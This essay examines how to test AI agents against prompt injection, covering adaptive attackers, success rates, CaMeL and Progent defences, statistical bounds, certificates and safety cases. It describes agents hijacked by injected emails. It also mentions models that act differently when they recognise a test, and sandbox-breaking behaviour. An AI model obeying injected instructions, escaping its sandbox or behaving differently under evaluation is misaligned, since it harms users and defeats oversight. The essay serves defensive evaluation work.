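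These conditions can greatly affect the results. Using GLM-5.3 as the attacker, Kurakin and colleagues succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in about 89 percent of their own scenarios within 150 attempts. With the same two models on AgentDojo, but with the extra protections on and only 25 attempts, they succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, or 7.5 percent. The attackers' goals in AgentDojo are openly malicious, which probably also helped the defender. Several conditions changed at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

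Hofer and colleagues also found that their best attack method succeeded on 45 percent of tasks against Qwen3-4B but on only about 5 percent against GPT-5. Attacks they developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5, so an attacker couldn't just practise on a free model and then attack a leading one.

The objection is a good reason not to read a 90 percent success rate as a forecast of what will happen to users. But static tests still overstate safety, because even a weak attacker can change an attack that fails. AutoDojo's attacker had little information and only six rounds, and still broke through a filter that had stopped every fixed attack. Many attackers can also practise on their own account with the same product. Once one person finds an attack that works, others can copy it.

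A fairer test would give the attacker the access and budget described in the threat model. A company that limits suspicious attempts could include that limit in the test, if it also accounts for attackers who use several accounts. Fixed attacks are still useful for checking that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness. A high attack success rate is a clear warning, but a low rate is hard to interpret.

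### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

Some designers assume that a clever enough text will fool the model. Rather than compete with attackers over wording, they use ordinary software to limit what the agent can do once the model is fooled.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a leading example. It makes a plan from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted material. A conventional program then carries out the plan. The program tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks this information before every action. A stranger's email can supply information that the plan calls for, but it can't add a step to the plan.

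Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive. In Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced the agent's ordinary usefulness the most on four of the five models.

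Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their study because an attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios, where the agent could plan without reading anything untrusted. They add that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks. Planning first protects the agent, but it can't plan how to complete a to-do list, for instance, before reading the list. Filters did worst on this kind of request.

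Other systems restrict agents less, such as Progent, which checks each action against a list of rules about what the agent may do for the current task. In Narisetty and colleagues' test with a small open model, Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack written specifically against it did no better, at 2.6 percent. But that attack used a single handwritten pattern, so the result is weak evidence of how Progent would hold up against a determined search. AutoDojo's search succeeded 7.7 percent of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4 percent with no defence. Progent reduced ordinary usefulness by at most 7 percentage points in those tests, so it may be a better compromise than CaMeL for some agents.

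Ordinary code also did well in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested whether attackers could extract secrets from a model. Over more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A program that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This was presumably an easy case for a program, because the testers had planted the secrets and could specify exactly what to look for. Writing a rule that separates fraudulent payments from genuine ones is much harder.

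Attackers can still look for gaps in the rules and labels. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, a system like CaMeL may treat that text as the user's own. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the amount and the payee may have to come from the bill, so software that permits the payment also has to decide whether to trust them. Asking the user to confirm a new payee would help, but an agent that asks about every detail saves little work.

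## What can a test show when the strongest attack is unknown?

One successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, but failed attacks, however many, show only that those attackers didn't find one with the methods and time they had. Someone else may already know an attack that works, or may invent one later.

A successful attack can also make the risk to customers look greater than it is, if the testers switched off protections that customers always have. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that professional attackers had broken Claude Opus 5 in 11 of 129 browser scenarios. But the attackers faced none of the usual safeguards, and the product being tested always runs with at least some of them.

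How much we learn from a failed search depends on how good the searchers are. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a system has a serious flaw, and hires a team that would find such a flaw 80 percent of the time. If the team finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 percent.

If the team would find the flaw 10 percent of the time, the probability falls only to 47 percent. Nobody knows how often a team would find flaws of an unknown kind, but testers can at least try their attacks on a system with a known weakness. AgentDojo's fixed attack would have failed this check on the undefended GPT-5 Mini.

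Opus 5's results in 40 coding scenarios show how much the attacker matters. The security firm Gray Swan supplied an automated attacker that made 200 attempts per scenario. In September, Anthropic published a retest that added a stronger attacker, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows results with the model's reasoning on and no special protection against injections.

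| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| July, original attacker | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| September, original attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| September, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |

The July and September tests aren't directly comparable because in September a filter sent some hacking-related requests to the older Opus 4.8, which gave 57 percent of the valid responses in the retest with the original attacker. But the stronger attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. That attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios, so the 91 percent figure doesn't predict what customers will face. It does show that the low rate in July depended heavily on the attacker Gray Swan had at the time.

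### How small chances add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A chance of 0.2 percent per attempt looks negligible, but it grows to about 3 percent over 15 attempts and 86 percent over 1,000.

Real attempts are seldom independent. On a benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a public contest, Anthropic's July figures for Opus 5 put the attack success rate at 0.2 percent for one attempt and 2.0 percent for 15. If the attempts were independent, the rate for 15 would be about 3 percent. Rounding could explain most of that difference, but the gap is much wider for some older models. The table adds figures for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and figures from VentureBeat for Opus 4.6 working through a graphical screen.

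| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

The reported rates are lower because successes cluster in scenarios that are easy to attack. In the July coding test, an attacker with a 0.56 percent chance of success on every attempt would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios. The real attacker broke 13, so it must have succeeded repeatedly in some of them.

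Clustering makes it risky to extrapolate. Suppose each attempt has a 6 percent chance of success in one scenario out of 30 and no chance in the other 29. The average success rate is then 0.2 percent for one attempt and 2.0 percent for 15, as Anthropic reported for Opus 5. After 1,000 attempts it would be only 3.3 percent, whereas it would be 86 percent if every attempt had an independent 0.2 percent chance in every scenario. We can't work out from the two published numbers what 1,000 attempts would achieve.

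The formula can also give too low an answer, because it assumes that the thousandth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. A real attacker learns from failures and changes the attack.

The attacker's goal also matters. A spy who wants one company's files has to break that company's agent, but a criminal may be happy with any victim. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent has a 0.2 percent chance of obeying it, the criminal will get two victims on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

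### What no successes can rule out

With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, the attackers did not break Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios. Let p be the share of all such scenarios that they could have broken. If the 129 were a random sample, the chance of breaking none of them would be (1 − p)^129. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3 percent.

If the true share were above 2.3 percent, a clean result would occur less than 5 percent of the time. This upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of trials without a success. An assessor therefore needs about 3,000 clean trials to support a claim that the share is below one in a thousand.

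It is safer to calculate the limit from the number of scenarios than from the number of attempts, because ten attempts at one scenario provide less evidence than single attempts at ten different ones. Counting all 1,290 attempts the attackers made, ten per scenario, would lower the limit to about 0.2 percent.

Small tests can easily miss a weakness. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, helped analyse a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Even the most resistant model was hijacked in about 0.5 percent of attempts. A random sample of 100 attempts against that model would have had a 61 percent chance of containing no successes.

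The 2.3 percent limit applies only to scenarios and attacks chosen in the same way as the 129. Anthropic picked those by hand, so they are not a random sample of what customers' agents encounter. For a similar browser test in September, testers developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 with full safeguards in that test either, but nobody had designed the attacks to get past it. Adding more scenarios would lower the calculated limit but provide no evidence about a new kind of attack.

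A sample with no successful attacks can also be misleading if something has already removed the difficult cases. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model, directly answered 2,826 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded. The 3/n rule therefore gives an upper limit of about 0.1 percent on the success rate for such requests. But the hacking filter had sent about 64 percent of all requests to Opus 4.8, and those may have been the more dangerous ones. Attacks on the whole system succeeded 57 percent of the time.

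### What a test report should state

A test report should state its threat model. The table lists the main points, with the original coding test of Opus 5 as an example.

| What to state | Coding test of Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| The attacker's goal | Make the agent follow an instruction hidden in its material |
| Access and knowledge | The attacker practised on the same 40 scenarios |
| Budget | 200 attempts per scenario |
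| Feedback | Results of earlier attempts, on older Claude models |
| Whether the attacker adapted | To older models, but not to Opus 5 |
| Whether the defender could respond | Repeated attempts carried no risk of detection |

Anthropic lists this test under adaptive attackers, and the attacker had indeed adapted while it trained. But Gray Swan then ran it unchanged against the newest models. It was therefore closer to a test with fixed attacks than the label suggests, and the success rate could have been higher if the attacker had trained against Opus 5. The missing defender pushes the other way, since a real attacker who tried 200 times might be caught. (On the defended cyber ranges, a quick response sometimes stopped an attack completely.)

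The budget should include computing power as well as the number of attempts. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI advises interpreting a model's measured cyber risk in light of the computing budget behind the estimate. It warns that tests that use little computing power can make models look less capable than they are.

Current government guidance includes NIST's classification of attacks, which gives testers a common vocabulary for the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Based on its own experiments on hijacking agents, CAISI advises testers to keep improving shared tests, adapt the attacks to new systems, report results for each type of task as well as overall, and try attacks more than once. Weights & Biases reports that repeating attacks raised their average success rate in those experiments from 57 to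 80 percent. Running a malicious script was among the attacks that worked most often, and it did far more damage than sending a harmless email, so an overall average would have hidden an important difference.

UK AISI's guidance is mainly about misuse, where the user is the attacker. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan, and AISI also provides a template for developers. CAISI's advice is more useful for designing the attacks, while AISI's is more useful for organising and documenting an assessment. The methods for agents are still unsettled. CAISI (2026) published a request for information in January on how to measure and improve agents' security.

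### Guarantees against unknown attacks

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof. For an image classifier, a certificate guarantees that no change smaller than a stated distance r can alter the classifier's answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a common way to produce certificates, called randomised smoothing. A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If that answer is far enough ahead, a small change to the original image can't overturn it. The certified distance is

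r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(E₀) − Φ⁻¹(E₁)),

where σ is the amount of noise, E₀ is a cautiously low estimate of the leading answer's share, and E₁ is a cautiously high estimate of the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90 and 10 percent, r is about 0.64. Because the shares come from a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

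The guarantee depends on how one measures distance. The usual measure squares the change in every number that makes up the image, adds the squares and takes the square root. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Changing all of them by 0.01 would be hard to see but would move the image about 3.9, far outside the certified 0.64. Rotating the image slightly can also move it beyond the certified distance.

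A certificate doesn't show that the answer is right, either. A classifier that gave every image the same label would receive a certificate for all of them. If an attacker altered an image before it reached the classifier, the certificate may apply to the wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers who can see the certificates learn where not to search for a successful attack.

They conclude that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. This is a fair criticism of certificates that people present as general protection. But if an attacker is limited to small changes of the specified kind, a certificate rules out even attacks that nobody has invented, which no number of failed attacks can do.

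Prompt injections don't fit this approach well because an attacker may write the whole email, leaving no original version from which to measure a small change. Systems such as CaMeL offer a different kind of guarantee by limiting which actions untrusted text can trigger. That guarantee depends on the software working correctly and on its rules forbidding the right actions.

### Safety cases and their assumptions

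A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes three kinds of argument that a developer can make. Each relies on a different assumption about the tests:

- **Inability:** The system can't do the harmful thing. This assumes that the testers brought out everything the system can do.
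- **Control:** The system can't do it with the existing safeguards in place. This assumes that nobody has a much better way around the safeguards than the testers did.
- **Trustworthiness:** The system could do it but consistently won't. This assumes that the system behaves the same way in use as in tests.

Models that recognise a test may behave differently during it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models generate text suggesting they may be in a test more often than other recent Claude models do. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

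In 2024, developers relied mostly on the argument that their models were unable to cause the harm in question, according to the template. That argument is becoming harder to make. For example, Claude Mythos Preview took over a small, weakly defended company network in AISI's tests, so developers can no longer say that no model could do this. As developers have to rely more on safeguards, the possibility of an unknown attack on those safeguards matters more. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example of a safety case built on safeguards against misuse.

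Writing out the argument that a system is safe shows what would still hold if a test had missed an attack. Suppose a company wants to show that its email agent can't lose more than $1,000 a day to fraud. It could point to a test in which no prompt injection succeeded, or to payment software that blocks transfers above a daily total of $1,000. A new kind of injection would defeat the argument from the test but not the one from the payment limit, as long as the agent can't change the limit or pay in some other way. Somebody still has to check those conditions, and the safety case will be wrong if it leaves out a route to the money.

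### Why results expire

Attackers keep learning after a test ends. In September, Anthropic used a version of Gray Swan's benchmark with nine more scenarios and about 670 more attacks than the one it used in July. The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.2 to 0.4 percent with one attempt and from 2.0 to 4.8 percent with 15. By then the hacking filter was also passing some requests to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic found that this did not make the agents less robust on this benchmark. The newer attacks and scenarios therefore probably explain most of the rise.

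The system changes too, and a new version isn't always safer. According to the blog cozypet, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 9.6 percent of the time against Opus 4.8, compared with 6.0 percent against the earlier Opus 4.7. A change outside the model can have a larger effect. In Anthropic's coding tests, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded only when a filter meant to stop people from using Fable for hacking had handed the request to Opus 4.8. The filter made the agent easier to hijack, which a test of Fable 5.1 without the filter would have missed.

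Published tests also lose value because developers can improve their scores without making their systems much safer. They can do this without training on the test, by reporting only their best result. Suppose a developer makes ten versions of an agent, and attackers could break each of them in 3 percent of scenarios. Each version has a 2 percent chance of getting through 129 random scenarios unbroken. If the ten results are independent, the chance that at least one version does so is 18 percent. A developer who publishes only that result can claim a 95 percent upper confidence limit of 2.3 percent on the share of scenarios in which attackers succeed, although the true figure is 3 percent.

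Comparisons between models can be unfair in the other direction. Gray Swan builds its benchmark from attacks submitted in contests. Models targeted in a contest usually do worse on the resulting benchmark because contestants tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic now leaves those models out of its comparisons. It has also stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases and the scores no longer distinguished one model from the next.

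Developers can make it harder to tune a model to a test by keeping the test's scenarios out of training, as Anthropic says it does with its browser test. But a developer who runs a secret test on every new version and releases the one that scores best is still tuning to that test.
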